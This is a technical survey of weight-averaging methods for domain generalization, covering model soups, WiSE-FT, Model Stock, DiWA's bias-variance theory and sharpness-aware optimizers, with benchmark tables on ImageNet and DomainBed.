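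Soups don't improve calibration the way ensembles do. When Wortsman and colleagues combined 20 CLIP networks that differed only in their random seeds, both the soup and the ensemble were more accurate than a single network, but only the ensemble was substantially better calibrated.

Soups added to the gains of other techniques. Averaging several networks, each already an average of weights from along its training run, raised accuracy further. SAM, the optimizer that seeks flat minima, raised the ImageNet accuracy of single CLIP networks from about 79.2% to 79.6% but lowered their accuracy under shift from 45.1% to 43.8%. A soup of two SAM networks reached 44.4% under shift, compared with 46.5% for a soup of two ordinary ones.

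### When soups fail

Extreme hyperparameters are the main risk when averaging fine-tuned networks. For the small CLIP model, learning rates of 0.00001 to 0.00002 typically worked best. At 0.0001 and above, fine-tuning moved the weights far from their starting point, and the error could rise steeply along the straight line between two networks' weights. Such networks were also less accurate individually, so the greedy rule usually excluded them. A uniform soup averages every network, and it beat the best single network on ImageNet only when all its members were accurate.

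Wortsman and colleagues tested soups on text classification by fine-tuning language models with learning rates that varied by a factor of a thousand. The uniform soup never beat the best single model, and for BERT-base the score for recognizing grammatical sentences fell from 59.1 to 0, no better than guessing. The greedy soup beat the best single model in 10 of 20 combinations of model and dataset and matched it in the others.

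A network may be unsuitable for a soup for reasons other than low accuracy. In the ViT-G experiment, the greedy procedure added networks trained with one variant of SAM but skipped those trained with another, because adding the latter caused a large drop in the soup's validation accuracy. The two variants differed only in whether all the processors that shared the training applied the same perturbation to the weights.

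Pretraining matters too. Soups of networks pretrained on ImageNet-22k, a larger version of ImageNet, gained less than soups of CLIP networks.

### Mixing in the pretrained weights

CLIP can classify pictures without any fine-tuning. It compares a picture with captions such as "a photo of a dog", one for each class, and picks the closest match. Fine-tuning this zero-shot model on ImageNet makes it much more accurate there but often less accurate on shifted data. To avoid the loss, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, averaged the weights before and after fine-tuning. Their method, WiSE-FT, uses

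θ_α = (1 − α)·θ₀ + α·θ₁,

where θ₀ are the zero-shot weights, θ₁ are the fine-tuned weights, and α sets the mix. The table shows accuracy for a large CLIP model.

| Test set | Zero-shot (α = 0) | Equal mix (α = 0.5) | Fine-tuned (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6 | 86.8 | 86.2 |
| ImageNetV2 | 70.5 | 79.5 | 76.8 |
| ImageNet-R | 89.0 | 89.4 | 79.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 60.9 | 64.7 | 57.9 |
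| ObjectNet | 69.1 | 71.1 | 63.3 |
| ImageNet-A | 77.7 | 79.9 | 65.4 |
| Mean of the five shifted sets | 73.4 | 76.9 | 68.6 |

An equal mix beat both original models on all six test sets. Under shift, it was 8.3 points better than the fine-tuned model and 3.5 points better than the zero-shot model. As α goes from 0 to 1, accuracy rises and then falls, staying above the straight line between its two endpoints. At α = 0.5, that line would give 81.4% on ImageNet and 71.0% under shift, more than five points below the actual results. Accuracy peaks at 87.1% on ImageNet and 77.4% under shift. Finding these peaks requires test data, but α = 0.5 comes within half a point of both. Wortsman and colleagues recommend this value when the developer knows nothing about the new domain.

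The gain extended to six more distribution shifts, in satellite images, wildlife photos, small images and video frames. On these shifts, the equal mix scored 1.7 to 23.2 points higher than the fine-tuned model, and it lost at most 0.3 points on the original data. Mixing in the zero-shot model helped even on the satellite and wildlife data, where that model alone scored below 30%.

WiSE-FT also makes the choice of hyperparameters matter less. In one comparison, a tenfold change in learning rate altered ImageNet accuracy by only 0.3 points but accuracy under shift by up to 8 points, which in-domain validation would not reveal. No hyperparameter tested gave a better combination of the two accuracies than varying α, and only an exponential moving average of the weights, another form of averaging, matched it.

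To explain the gain, Wortsman and colleagues studied the simpler case of fine-tuning only the final layer, where averaging the weights is the same as averaging the two models' raw scores. The models often erred on different pictures, and each tended to be more confident where it was more accurate, which was on ImageNet for the fine-tuned model and under shift for the zero-shot model. The more confident model has more influence on the average, so the average leans towards the better model without any information about where a picture comes from. When all the layers change, averaging weights is no longer the same as averaging scores, and its success depends on error staying low along the line between the two sets of weights.

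A soup and WiSE-FT therefore serve different purposes. A soup cancels much of the random scatter of separate runs around their common centre. WiSE-FT partly undoes fine-tuning to preserve what the model learned in pretraining, so it would change the result even if every run ended at the same point. The two effects can add up. In the soup study, Wortsman and colleagues found that soups outperformed every mix of a single network with its starting point, and that mixing the soups with the starting point raised accuracy under shift further.

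WiSE-FT needs a pretrained model that can already perform the task. The ResNet-50 usually used on DomainBed cannot, because its final layer predicts ImageNet classes. WiSE-FT also needs the fine-tuned weights to stay in the same low-loss region as the pretrained ones. *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023) reports that an intermediate value of α no longer worked well with its method of fine-tuning CLIP, possibly because the weights had left that region.

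### Model Stock: replacing many runs with two

*Model Stock* (Jang, Yun and Han, 2024) uses the pretrained weights to reduce the number of fine-tuning runs a soup needs. Jang and colleagues fine-tuned a CLIP model 50 times with different random seeds. In each layer, the weights from all 50 runs were almost the same distance from the pretrained weights, and the angle between any two runs was almost the same. We would expect this if each run added independent random noise to a common centre μ, because random vectors in a high-dimensional space have nearly equal lengths and are nearly perpendicular to one another.

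The angle between two runs then shows how noisy they are. Let the pretrained weights be the origin, so that the runs end at w₁ = μ + e₁ and w₂ = μ + e₂, where the noise vectors have length s and are perpendicular to μ and to each other. The angle θ between w₁ and w₂ satisfies cos θ = ‖μ‖²/(‖μ‖² + s²). On the line from the pretrained weights to the average of the two runs, the point closest to μ lies at the fraction

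t = ‖μ‖²/(‖μ‖² + s²/2) = 2 cos θ/(1 + cos θ).

At an angle of 60°, for example, t is ⅔, so the merged layer is two thirds fine-tuned average and one third pretrained weights. It would be 1 if the runs had moved in the same direction, and 0 if they had moved at right angles, since they would then have no change in common. Model Stock calculates t separately for each layer, without validation data. The standard version merges the networks after every epoch and continues training from the result.

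A version that merges only once, after training, allows a direct comparison with plain averages of the same networks.

| Weights | Distance from the centre | ImageNet accuracy | Mean accuracy under shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fine-tuned network | 13.1 | 79.7 | 46.4 |
| Average of two | 9.2 | 80.2 | 47.8 |
| Average of three | 7.4 | 80.4 | 48.2 |
| Average of all 50, used as the centre | 0 | 80.6 | 48.9 |
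| Model Stock from two | 7.6 | 80.3 | 50.4 |
| Model Stock from three | 6.5 | 80.4 | 50.2 |

Jang and colleagues conclude that closeness to the centre, μ, explains the gains of both soups and WiSE-FT, because mixing in some of the pretrained weights brings a single network closer to μ. Their ImageNet results fit this explanation, but their results under shift do not. Under shift, Model Stock from two networks beats the centre by 1.5 points despite being 7.6 away from it, so keeping some of the pretrained weights must help in some way other than by removing noise.

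In another experiment, Jang and colleagues tested whether soups benefit from varied hyperparameters. Mixing two single networks trained with different settings improved ImageNet accuracy. But when they first averaged 20 runs for each setting and then mixed the two averages, mixing no longer helped. This suggests that, at least on ImageNet, the gain came from reducing noise rather than from combining different settings. They did not measure accuracy under distribution shift, where diversity might matter more.

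In the full comparison, Model Stock required training two networks, while the soups required 48. Model Stock scored 79.9% on ImageNet and 51.0% under distribution shift, compared with 80.4% and 50.8% for the greedy soup and 79.8% and 52.1% for the uniform soup. With longer training and stronger data augmentation, it scored slightly higher than a greedy soup from 71 networks on ImageNet (81.2% against 81.0%) but lower under shift (48.7% against 50.8%). If the developer has to run a hyperparameter search anyway, Model Stock saves less training than the network counts suggest, because a soup reuses the networks from the search.

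### Recycling other people's models

Soups that start from one set of pretrained weights can only be so diverse. DiWA, the form of soup that Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues developed for DomainBed, has this limit too. Ramé, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Model Ratatouille*, tried to loosen it by recycling models that others had already fine-tuned for different tasks:

1. Start with copies of one pretrained network, each fine-tuned on a different auxiliary task, along with the original network.
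2. Train a new final layer for the main task on top of the original network, and give every copy that same layer.
3. Fine-tune each copy separately on the main task.
4. Average the resulting weights, either uniformly or with the greedy rule.

The copies no longer share a starting point, so their average is not guaranteed to work. Ramé and colleagues expect low loss along the lines between their weights if the tasks are similar enough and the hyperparameters are moderate. An alternative called fusing averages the auxiliary models first and fine-tunes the result once, but it brought only marginal gains on DomainBed. Ramé and colleagues suggest that averaging so early destroys the models' diversity before the main task can benefit from it.

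With 20 runs per method and the usual ResNet-50, recycling reached 73.1% accuracy on OfficeHome, compared with 72.1% for a uniform soup, and 51.8% on TerraIncognita, compared with 51.4%. If the auxiliary models are already available, training takes no more compute than an ordinary hyperparameter search. But an auxiliary dataset may contain the kind of image that the benchmark holds out, such as clipart, so the target domain may not be entirely unseen.

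A simpler way to get diverse networks is to train them with different data augmentations. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned three CLIP networks with weak, medium and strong augmentation, and their soup scored 80.2% on ImageNet and 48.0% under distribution shift. A single network trained three times as long on a random mix of the three augmentations scored 78.4% and 42.2%, so extra training does not explain the gain. *DART* (2023) averages repeatedly during training. It trains branches with different augmentations, averages them, and starts new branches from the average, so the branches stay close enough to average again. The paper reports state-of-the-art results on DomainBed.

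### Does averaging help on pictures that CLIP has not learned well?

Much of the benefit of averaging on CLIP could come from preserving what the model already knows. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues provide a way to check this in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2024). For every picture in the five DomainBed datasets, they measured how closely an open version of CLIP matched the picture with its correct label before fine-tuning. They removed pictures with a similarity below 0.15, many of which were mislabeled, and those above 0.4, which often contained the class name as text. They called the remaining pictures well aligned if their similarity was above 0.21 and poorly aligned if it was below.

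They then fine-tuned the model in the usual way, on complete source domains, and tested it on the two groups separately. The table gives accuracy averaged over the datasets. MIRO keeps the network's internal features close to those of the pretrained model. CLIPood averages the pretrained and fine-tuned weights and uses a loss that involves CLIP's text encoder.

| Method | Well aligned | Poorly aligned |
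|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot model | 79.0 | 48.1 |
| ERM | 71.1 | 47.0 |
| SWAD | 78.6 | 51.1 |
| SMA | 79.8 | 53.0 |
| MIRO | 81.7 | 52.4 |
| MIRO with SWAD | 83.6 | 55.3 |
| MIRO with SMA | 84.1 | 57.2 |
| CLIPood | 84.7 | 57.1 |
| Trained on the target domain as well | 91.0 | 75.8 |

Averaging also helps on poorly aligned pictures, but by less. SMA improved on ERM by 8.7 points on well-aligned pictures and 6.0 on poorly aligned ones, where it helped on all five datasets. It eliminated 30% of ERM's errors on well-aligned pictures but only 11% on poorly aligned ones. SWAD gained less than SMA in both groups. Teterwak and colleagues suspect that SWAD overfits to the source domains because it uses source data to set its averaging window.

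On well-aligned images, ordinary fine-tuning (ERM) lowered accuracy from 79.0% to 71.1%. SMA scored only 0.8 points above the zero-shot model, so most of its gain over ERM there comes from preventing forgetting. On poorly aligned images, SMA scored 4.9 points above the zero-shot model, which suggests that it also learned something new. But almost three quarters of that lead comes from the wildlife photos of TerraIncognita, where accuracy rose from 4.5% to 22.2%. On VLCS, SMA was slightly worse than the zero-shot model.

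The results with MIRO help to separate the two effects, because MIRO already protects the pretrained features. Adding SMA to MIRO gained 2.4 points on well-aligned pictures and 4.8 on poorly aligned ones, while adding SWAD gained 1.9 and 2.9. So when another method already prevents forgetting, averaging helps most on poorly aligned pictures, where pretraining helps least. However, poor alignment does not prove that such pictures were missing from the pretraining data. Teterwak and colleagues found that the similarity of a test picture to its nearest match in that data predicted accuracy only weakly, and that low alignment often meant that the labelled object was small or surrounded by other things.

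## DiWA and the variance explanation

Diverse Weight Averaging (DiWA) is a form of model soup designed for domain generalization. Ramé and colleagues developed it from a theory of why weight averaging helps on new domains. They argue that an averaged network behaves like an ensemble and gains accuracy because the random differences between its members cancel, and that flatness alone cannot explain the gains.

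### Averaging separate runs

SWAD and SMA average checkpoints from one training run. Such checkpoints share their hyperparameters and the order of the training data, so they tend to make the same errors. DiWA averages networks from separate runs:

1. Give every run the same starting weights, a pretrained ResNet-50 with one new final layer.
2. Fine-tune each copy on the pooled source domains, with its own hyperparameters, batch order and data augmentation.
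3. Keep the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy from each run.
4. Average all of these checkpoints (uniform selection), or choose among them with the greedy rule from model soups (restricted selection).

The new final layer can start from random values or from values learned by linear probing, which trains that layer alone while the rest of the network stays frozen. Fine-tuning moves the weights less when it starts from a probed layer, so the runs end closer together.

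Hyperparameters have to stay within mild ranges. DomainBed's usual search draws learning rates from 0.00001 to about 0.0003 and batch sizes from 8 to 45. DiWA uses learning rates of 0.00001, 0.00003 or 0.00005 and a fixed batch size of 32. The table shows results without these precautions, with the art pictures of OfficeHome as the target domain.

| Starting final layer | Hyperparameters | DiWA, 20 runs | Ensemble, 20 runs | DiWA, 60 runs | Ensemble, 60 runs |
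|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same for all runs | mild | 67.3 | 66.1 | 67.7 | 66.5 |
| Different | mild | 65.0 | 67.5 | 65.9 | 68.5 |
| Same for all runs | wide | 56.6 | 64.3 | 59.5 | 64.7 |

DiWA with wide hyperparameter ranges did worse than a single ERM network with mild hyperparameters, which scored 62.9%. Using different final layers made DiWA worse but the ensemble better, and an ensemble had the best result in the table. Weight averaging can benefit only from kinds of diversity that still let the networks' weights be averaged without losing accuracy.

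### Splitting the error into four parts

The theory considers all the networks that a training procedure might produce. Let f̄(x) be their mean prediction for a picture x with correct answer y. For squared loss, the expected error of a single network has two parts:

- The squared bias, (y − f̄(x))², is the error of the mean prediction. It remains however many networks the developer averages.
- The variance is the mean squared distance between one network's prediction and f̄(x).

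In an ensemble of M networks, each network's prediction is the expected prediction f̄(x) plus a deviation, and the ensemble's deviation is the mean of the M individual ones. Squaring the sum of these deviations gives M terms that each average to the variance and M(M − 1) cross terms that each average to the covariance, which measures how far two networks deviate in the same direction. Dividing by M² gives the ensemble's variance, var/M + cov·(M − 1)/M.

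A Taylor expansion extends this result to weight averaging. Let Δₘ = θₘ − θ_WA be the difference between one network's weights and the average. Then

f(x, θₘ) = f(x, θ_WA) + ∇f(x, θ_WA)·Δₘ + O(‖Δₘ‖²).

The differences Δₘ add up to zero, so the middle term disappears when we average over the M networks. The ensemble and the averaged network therefore differ only by terms of second order in the distances. Ramé and colleagues combine the two steps into one formula:

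expected error = E[bias² + (1/M)·var + ((M − 1)/M)·cov] + O(Δ̄²).

Here E is the mean over the target domain, and Δ̄² is the expected squared distance between the average and the member furthest from it. The DiWA paper calls the last term locality.

Suppose the squared bias is 0.10, the variance is 0.08, and the locality term is small enough to ignore. A single network has an expected error of 0.18. If we average 20 checkpoints from one run, with a covariance of 0.06, the error is 0.10 + 0.004 + 0.057 = 0.161. With 20 separate runs and a covariance of 0.02, it is 0.10 + 0.004 + 0.019 = 0.123. With five separate runs it would be 0.132, and with 60 it would be 0.121. Adding more runs cannot bring the error below 0.12 unless the covariance or the bias also falls.

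The formula assumes that all M networks come from the same distribution. This is false for checkpoints listed in training order, since later ones have trained for more steps. Ramé and colleagues avoid the problem by treating the checkpoints as randomly ordered, which does not change their average.

There is a trade-off between covariance and locality. Networks that differ more have a lower covariance but usually lie further apart, where the approximation fails. In practice, DiWA relaxes the locality requirement and requires only low loss along the straight lines between the networks.

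### How each kind of shift enters

The bias formula depends on what the target domain shares with the sources. Ramé and colleagues assume that the mean prediction is almost correct on the source domains, which requires a large enough network and representative training data. The squared bias on the target is then approximately

∫_both (f_T(x) − f_S(x))² p_T(x) dx + ∫_new (f_T(x) − f̄(x))² p_T(x) dx,

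where f_S and f_T are the correct labelling rules in the source and target, and p_T is the probability density of target inputs. The first integral covers inputs that can occur in both domains. It grows when the correct label for the same input changes, which is correlation shift. Averaging cannot help here because every network has learned the source rule. On Colored MNIST, accordingly, a uniform DiWA average scored 50.8%, against 51.7% for ERM.

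The second integral covers inputs that occur only in the target domain. Such inputs make up diversity shift, so bias is not tied to correlation shift alone. If the networks all give the same wrong answer for an unfamiliar sketch, the error counts as bias and averaging does not remove it. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge this term and suggest better pretraining to reduce it, since two pictures with different pixels may still have similar features.

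To link variance to diversity shift, they treat the network as a Gaussian process, a standard model for very wide networks. This "kernel regime" has a fixed similarity function K(x, x′) between any two pictures. They also assume that all training pictures have the same self-similarity λ and almost no similarity to one another. The variance at a target picture x is then roughly

var(x) = K(x, x) − (1/λ) Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ)²,

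where the sum runs over the training pictures xᵢ. Each similar training picture removes some of the uncertainty. For example, let λ and K(x, x) both be 1. A new photo whose similarity to two training photos is 0.6 and 0.4 has a variance of 1 − 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.48. A sketch with a similarity of 0.1 to each has a variance of 0.98.

Averaging the formula over the target images gives an expression that contains the squared maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two datasets computed from similarities between their examples. All else equal, the variance rises with this distance. This matches the intuition that training data only weakly constrain predictions on distant inputs, so separate runs can make different predictions there even if their in-domain predictions match.

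The assumptions are strong for a fine-tuned ResNet-50. Training tends to make the network represent images of the same class similarly, and Ramé and colleagues only sketch how the proof might allow for that. They also fix the starting weights and vary the rest of the procedure, whereas in the usual theory of wide networks the randomness comes from the starting weights. It is therefore unclear whether the formula describes DiWA's runs.

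### Results on DomainBed

For each target domain, Ramé and colleagues trained 20 networks on each of three splits of the source data. They did this with both kinds of final layer, for a total of 2,640 runs. ERM and SMA use the run with the highest validation accuracy out of each 20. The version with 60 runs pools the three splits, so it has no standard error.

| Method | PACS | VLCS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | DomainNet | Average |
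|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Random final layer* | | | | | | |
| ERM | 85.5 | 77.6 | 67.4 | 48.3 | 44.1 | 64.6 |
| SMA | 87.9 | 78.4 | 70.3 | 49.9 | 46.4 | 66.6 |
| Ensemble of 20 | 88.0 | 78.7 | 70.5 | 51.0 | 47.4 | 67.1 |
| DiWA, restricted | 87.9 | 79.2 | 70.5 | 50.5 | 46.7 | 67.0 |
| DiWA, all 20 | 88.8 | 79.1 | 71.0 | 48.9 | 46.1 | 66.8 |
| DiWA, all 60 | 89.0 | 79.4 | 71.6 | 49.0 | 46.3 | 67.1 |
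| *Linear-probed final layer* | | | | | | |
| ERM | 85.9 | 78.1 | 69.4 | 50.4 | 44.3 | 65.6 |
| SMA | 87.8 | 78.5 | 71.5 | 51.4 | 46.6 | 67.1 |
| Ensemble of 20 | 88.1 | 78.5 | 71.7 | 50.8 | 47.0 | 67.2 |
| DiWA, restricted | 88.0 | 78.5 | 71.5 | 51.6 | 47.7 | 67.5 |
| DiWA, all 20 | 88.7 | 78.4 | 72.1 | 51.4 | 47.4 | 67.6 |
| DiWA, all 60 | 89.0 | 78.6 | 72.8 | 51.9 | 47.7 | 68.0 |

DiWA's best version reached 68.0%, 1.1 points above SWAD's published 66.9%. Part of this lead comes from linear probing, which raised ERM by one point and which SWAD did not use. Under the same conditions, averaging 20 separate runs beat SMA, which averages within one run, by 0.2 points with a random final layer and 0.5 with a probed one. Averaging five runs with probing only matched SMA, at 67.1%. Averaging separate runs therefore improves on SMA, but by much less than SMA improves on ERM.

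With probing, going from 20 to 60 runs also raised the gain over ERM from 2.0 to 2.4 points, which is more than the number of runs alone would suggest. According to the formula, tripling the runs should add only about 4% to the reduction in error if the covariance stays the same. The three data splits probably contributed, because networks trained on different pictures differ more. More than 99% of the source pictures are in at least one of the three training sets.

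DiWA performed relatively poorly on TerraIncognita. With a random final layer, the uniform average scored 48.9%, barely above ERM and below both SMA and the ensemble. At camera location L100 it scored 52.2%, compared with 56.3% for ERM, though ERM's standard error there was 2.9 points. Ramé and colleagues attribute the poor results to a few bad runs. Restricted selection, which left some runs out, raised the score to 50.5%, while linear probing raised the uniform average's score to 51.4%.

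### Three objections to flatness

Ramé and colleagues first object that the robust-risk bound in the SWAD paper adds flatness and shift as separate terms, so it cannot explain why averaging should be especially useful on new domains.

The objection is correct about that bound, which was too loose to explain the gains anyway, but it does not rule out a connection between flatness and distribution shift. *Towards Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization Bounds via Sharpness* (2024) derives a different kind of bound, in which the curvature of the loss at the training examples limits a measure of the model's robustness. Because robustness concerns changes in the input, this approach could connect flatness to shift.

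The second objection is that SAM did worse than weight averaging in an experiment, although it searches for flat minima directly and should do better if flatness is what matters. Ramé and colleagues compared the two with the art pictures of OfficeHome as the target. SAM scored 63.5%, compared with 65.0% for weight averaging (SMA) and 62.9% for ERM, even though its solutions were about as flat as SMA's or flatter on both the source and target data.

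Whether SAM is really as flat depends on the measurement. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, has one eigenvalue for each of a set of perpendicular directions, equal to the curvature along that direction. Ramé and colleagues used its trace, the sum of these curvatures. *Exploring Flat Minima for Domain Generalization with Large Learning Rates* (2023) compares the largest eigenvalue, which describes only the steepest direction:

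| Method | Largest eigenvalue | Rise in loss after a step of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 188 | 0.94 |
| SWAD | 106 | 0.53 |
| Lookahead with a large learning rate | 51 | 0.26 |
| SAM | 38 | 0.19 |

Lookahead is an optimizer that repeatedly takes several steps and then moves part of the way back. The last column is half the eigenvalue times the squared step length, assuming constant curvature. By this measure, SAM's solution is much flatter than SWAD's, which strengthens the objection.

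On PACS, however, Cha and colleagues found SWAD flatter than SAM when they averaged the rise in loss over random directions. For a small step of length γ, this average equals γ² times the trace of the Hessian, divided by twice the number of weights, so it should agree with the measure that Ramé and colleagues used. The dataset, the step length or the settings of SAM may explain why the two results differ. The second objection therefore holds for some measures and datasets but not all.

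The third objection comes from combining SAM with averaging, both of which are supposed to find flat minima. On OfficeHome, SMA with SAM produced flatter solutions than either alone but was no more accurate on the art pictures than SMA without SAM. In the SWAD paper, adding SAM lowered average accuracy on DomainBed from 66.9% to 65.5%.

| Dataset | SWAD | SWAD with SAM | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
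| PACS | 88.1 | 87.1 | −1.0 |
| VLCS | 79.1 | 78.5 | −0.6 |
| OfficeHome | 70.6 | 69.9 | −0.7 |
| TerraIncognita | 50.0 | 45.3 | −4.7 |
| DomainNet | 46.5 | 46.5 | 0.0 |

Two thirds of the drop comes from TerraIncognita, where SAM alone was already worse than ERM. On the other four datasets, the mean drop is 0.6 points. Cha and colleagues also used SAM's default settings in the combination instead of tuning them. *When Do Flat Minima Optimizers Work?* (2022) reports that such optimizers are highly sensitive to their additional hyperparameters.

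DiWA provides a fairer comparison because Ramé and colleagues drew SAM's radius from six values. On the art pictures, SAM raised the accuracy of a single network by 0.6 points but lowered that of a 20-run average from 67.3% to 66.7%. Averaging 20 runs improved accuracy by 3.2 points with SAM, compared with 4.4 points with ordinary training. SAM lowered the accuracy of a 60-run average by 0.3 points.

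Ramé and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to a loss of diversity, because checkpoints along a SAM run made mistakes on the same images more often than checkpoints along an ERM run. They suspect that SAM makes a network's features less varied. Cha and colleagues, who favour flatness, had already suggested that SAM reduces the diversity available for averaging. However, Ramé and colleagues measured diversity within single runs, whereas DiWA averages networks from separate runs, whose diversity under SAM may differ. In the model soup study, too, adding a second network helped less under distribution shift with SAM than with ordinary training.

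### How well does variance explain the gains?

The direct evidence for the variance explanation comes from experiments on diversity. Ramé and colleagues measured the diversity of two networks by dividing the number of pictures that only one got wrong by the number that both got wrong. They then averaged the weights of two to nine networks at a time and compared the accuracy of the averaged network with the mean accuracy of its members.

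Averaging helped more when the networks were more diverse, and the effect of diversity grew with the number of networks M, as the factor (M − 1)/M predicts. Networks from separate runs were more diverse than checkpoints from one run. Ramé and colleagues also ranked 60 sets of weights by validation accuracy and averaged the best one, the best two, and so on up to all 60. Weights from 60 runs and from a single good run started at the same accuracy, but as more weights were added, the average over separate runs gradually became the more accurate one.

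Ramé and colleagues ran these tests on the art pictures of OfficeHome and repeated the main ones only on the art pictures of PACS. They measured flatness only on OfficeHome. The tests measure disagreement and accuracy, while the formula concerns variance and covariance under squared loss. The theory predicts a correlation between diversity and gain, but so would almost any account that treats averaging as a form of ensembling.

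The more specific claim is that averaging helps because diversity shift raises the variance. If so, we might expect larger gains on datasets with more diversity shift. The table lists the diversity shift Ye and colleagues measured alongside the gains over ERM from 20 runs with a random final layer.

| Dataset | Diversity shift | Gain of the ensemble | Gain of DiWA |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerraIncognita | 0.92 | 2.7 | 0.6 |
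| PACS | 0.81 | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| DomainNet | 0.43 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| OfficeHome | 0.17 | 3.1 | 3.6 |

DiWA gained the most where the measured shift was smallest and the least where it was largest. Bad runs may explain its result on TerraIncognita, but the ensemble, which does not need weights that can be averaged, gained about the same on every dataset. Four datasets of different difficulty cannot refute the theory, and the features used to measure shift differ from the similarity function in the proof. Still, there is no sign in the benchmark that the benefit grows with diversity shift. SMA's results on mixed domains are consistent with this, since on OfficeHome it gained more without any shift than on unseen domains.

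The claim that variance dominates the error under diversity shift is also hard to reconcile with results on DomainBed. If the source data and starting weights are fixed, as they are in the proof about variance, independent runs share no randomness. Their covariance is therefore zero, and averaging 20 of them removes 95% of the variance. If variance were the main part of the error, most of the error should disappear. On DomainBed, averaging 20 runs with a random final layer eliminated only about 6% of ERM's errors. The comparison is rough, because accuracy is not squared loss and the ERM network was the best of 20 on validation data, but it suggests that the runs share most of their errors on an unseen domain.

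Direct measurements support this. In *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2020) estimated the bias and variance of image classifiers. In their main experiment, they split the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images into halves, trained a network on each, and repeated this with three random splits. They estimated the variance as half the squared distance between the two networks' predictions and took the rest of the error as bias. When they evaluated networks on shifted data, most of the drop in accuracy came from higher bias, and the variance rose only slightly.

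Yang and colleagues trained their networks from scratch, so the balance between bias and variance may be different after fine-tuning from ImageNet. Their finding is also compatible with a weaker version of the variance explanation: even if bias causes most of the errors, averaging can still help entirely by reducing variance. Averaging would then give a modest improvement that also appears in-domain. This fits the size of the gains on DomainBed better than the claim that variance dominates.

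Variance alone also doesn't explain why DiWA sometimes beats the ensemble it is meant to approximate. With 20 runs on OfficeHome's art pictures, DiWA led by 1.2 points. DiWA's formula attributes any such difference to the locality term, which contains the second-order effects that the Taylor expansion leaves out. Ramé and colleagues point to the formula from the model soup study as a possible explanation. In that formula, the difference between soup and ensemble depends partly on the curvature of the loss between the networks, so the shape of the loss again becomes part of the explanation, through the locality term.

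A final experiment by Ramé and colleagues suggests that averaging improves the features inside the network. They took networks trained on the three OfficeHome domains other than art and retrained only the final layer on some of the art pictures. This uses target data, so it goes beyond domain generalization. With 20% of the art pictures, DiWA's features gave 70.4% accuracy and ERM's gave 68.0%. With 80%, the figures were 78.1% and 74.7%. Features from ImageNet pretraining alone gave 74.4% with 80% of the pictures, almost as much as ERM's, so ordinary fine-tuning on the source domains had added very little.

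### Later evidence on diversity and flatness

Later work confirms that more diversity can help, within limits. The recycled models of Model Ratatouille gained slightly over a uniform soup, but in the ERM++ study, averaging single-domain copies did worse than averaging along one run. Low covariance helps little if it comes from members that are individually worse.

Researchers have continued to explain averaging by flatness. *Balanced Direction from Multifarious Choices* (2025) describes model averaging as a search for flat minima that protects against differences between the training and test loss. Its method averages models adapted to individual domains within each training iteration, to keep the network from favouring any one domain. The paper reports that this works well together with averaging over the whole run. This result is consistent with both the flatness and variance explanations,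 since both allow the benefits of two forms of averaging to add up.

*Flatness-aware Curriculum Learning via Adversarial Difficulty* (2025) is more relevant to the objections because it builds on SAM and reports a notable improvement over its baselines on TerraIncognita. This suggests that searching for flat minima does not inherently lead to SAM's poor result on that dataset. But the method also changes how training uses easy and difficult examples, and it uses a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet without labels, so its scores are not comparable with those of SWAD or DiWA.

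*Flatness and Gradient Alignment Are Both Necessary* (2026) offers another reason why equally flat solutions might differ in accuracy. It argues that the gradients of the individual source domains must also agree, and gives a counterexample in which flatness and agreement do not occur together. As a simple illustration, suppose that a model has one weight θ and that its loss is 1 + θ in one source domain and 1 − θ in the other, for θ between −1 and 1. The pooled loss is 1 everywhere, which is perfectly flat, but every change that helps one domain harms the other. At θ = 1, a target domain that resembles the first source would have a loss of 2, and the developer could not detect this from the flatness of the pooled loss.

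## Sharpness-aware optimizers built for domain generalization

SAM searches for flat minima during training without averaging weights. On DomainBed, it has improved results less than weight averaging has, and adding it to SWAD made the results worse. Several groups have therefore redesigned SAM for domain generalization, each to address a different fault in the original method.

### From the worst case to two gradients

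Foret and colleagues introduced SAM in 2021. Its objective is to find the weights with the lowest worst-case loss within a radius ρ:

min_θ max_{‖Δ‖ ≤ ρ} R(θ + Δ).

Searching the whole ball of radius ρ at every training step would take far too long. Chen and Zhou (2026), in *Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, set out the approximations that make the method practical:

1. Compute the ordinary gradient g = ∇R(θ). Close to θ, the loss is roughly R(θ) + g·Δ, which rises fastest along g. The worst point in the ball is therefore roughly θ + Δ*, with Δ* = ρ·g/‖g‖.
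2. Compute a second gradient at this uphill point, ∇R(θ + Δ*). The exact derivative of the objective would also account for how Δ* changes with θ, which requires second derivatives. SAM leaves that part out and treats Δ* as a constant.
3. Return to the original weights and apply the second gradient there: θ ← θ − η·∇R(θ + Δ*), where η is the learning rate.

Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, and the loss is 5a² + ½b², which is ten times as curved along a as along b. At (0.1, 1) the gradient is (1, 1), so ordinary training changes both weights equally. With ρ = 0.1, SAM's uphill point is about (0.171, 1.071), where the gradient is (1.71, 1.07). SAM therefore takes a larger step along a, the sharper direction, than along b.

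For a small radius ρ, the second gradient is approximately g + ρ·Hg/‖g‖, where H is the Hessian. The added term is the gradient of ρ‖g‖, so SAM behaves like ordinary training with a penalty on the length of the gradient. The derivative that SAM leaves out in step 2 affects only terms of order ρ².

Chen and Zhou argue that SAM works because its second gradient, computed after an uphill step and applied at the original weights, usually points closer to the highest loss in the neighbourhood than the first gradient does. They warn against the common misreading that applying a gradient from one point at another automatically lowers the worst loss nearby. The second gradient is often only a rough approximation of the direction to the highest loss, and the approximation can get worse when the optimizer takes several uphill steps instead of one. This may explain why multi-step SAM has not worked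 as well as researchers expected.

SAM computes a second gradient at each step, which roughly doubles training time. In *DGSAM*, Song, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured 0.11 seconds per step on PACS for ERM and 0.22 for SAM. SAM does not change how much compute the trained network needs to run.

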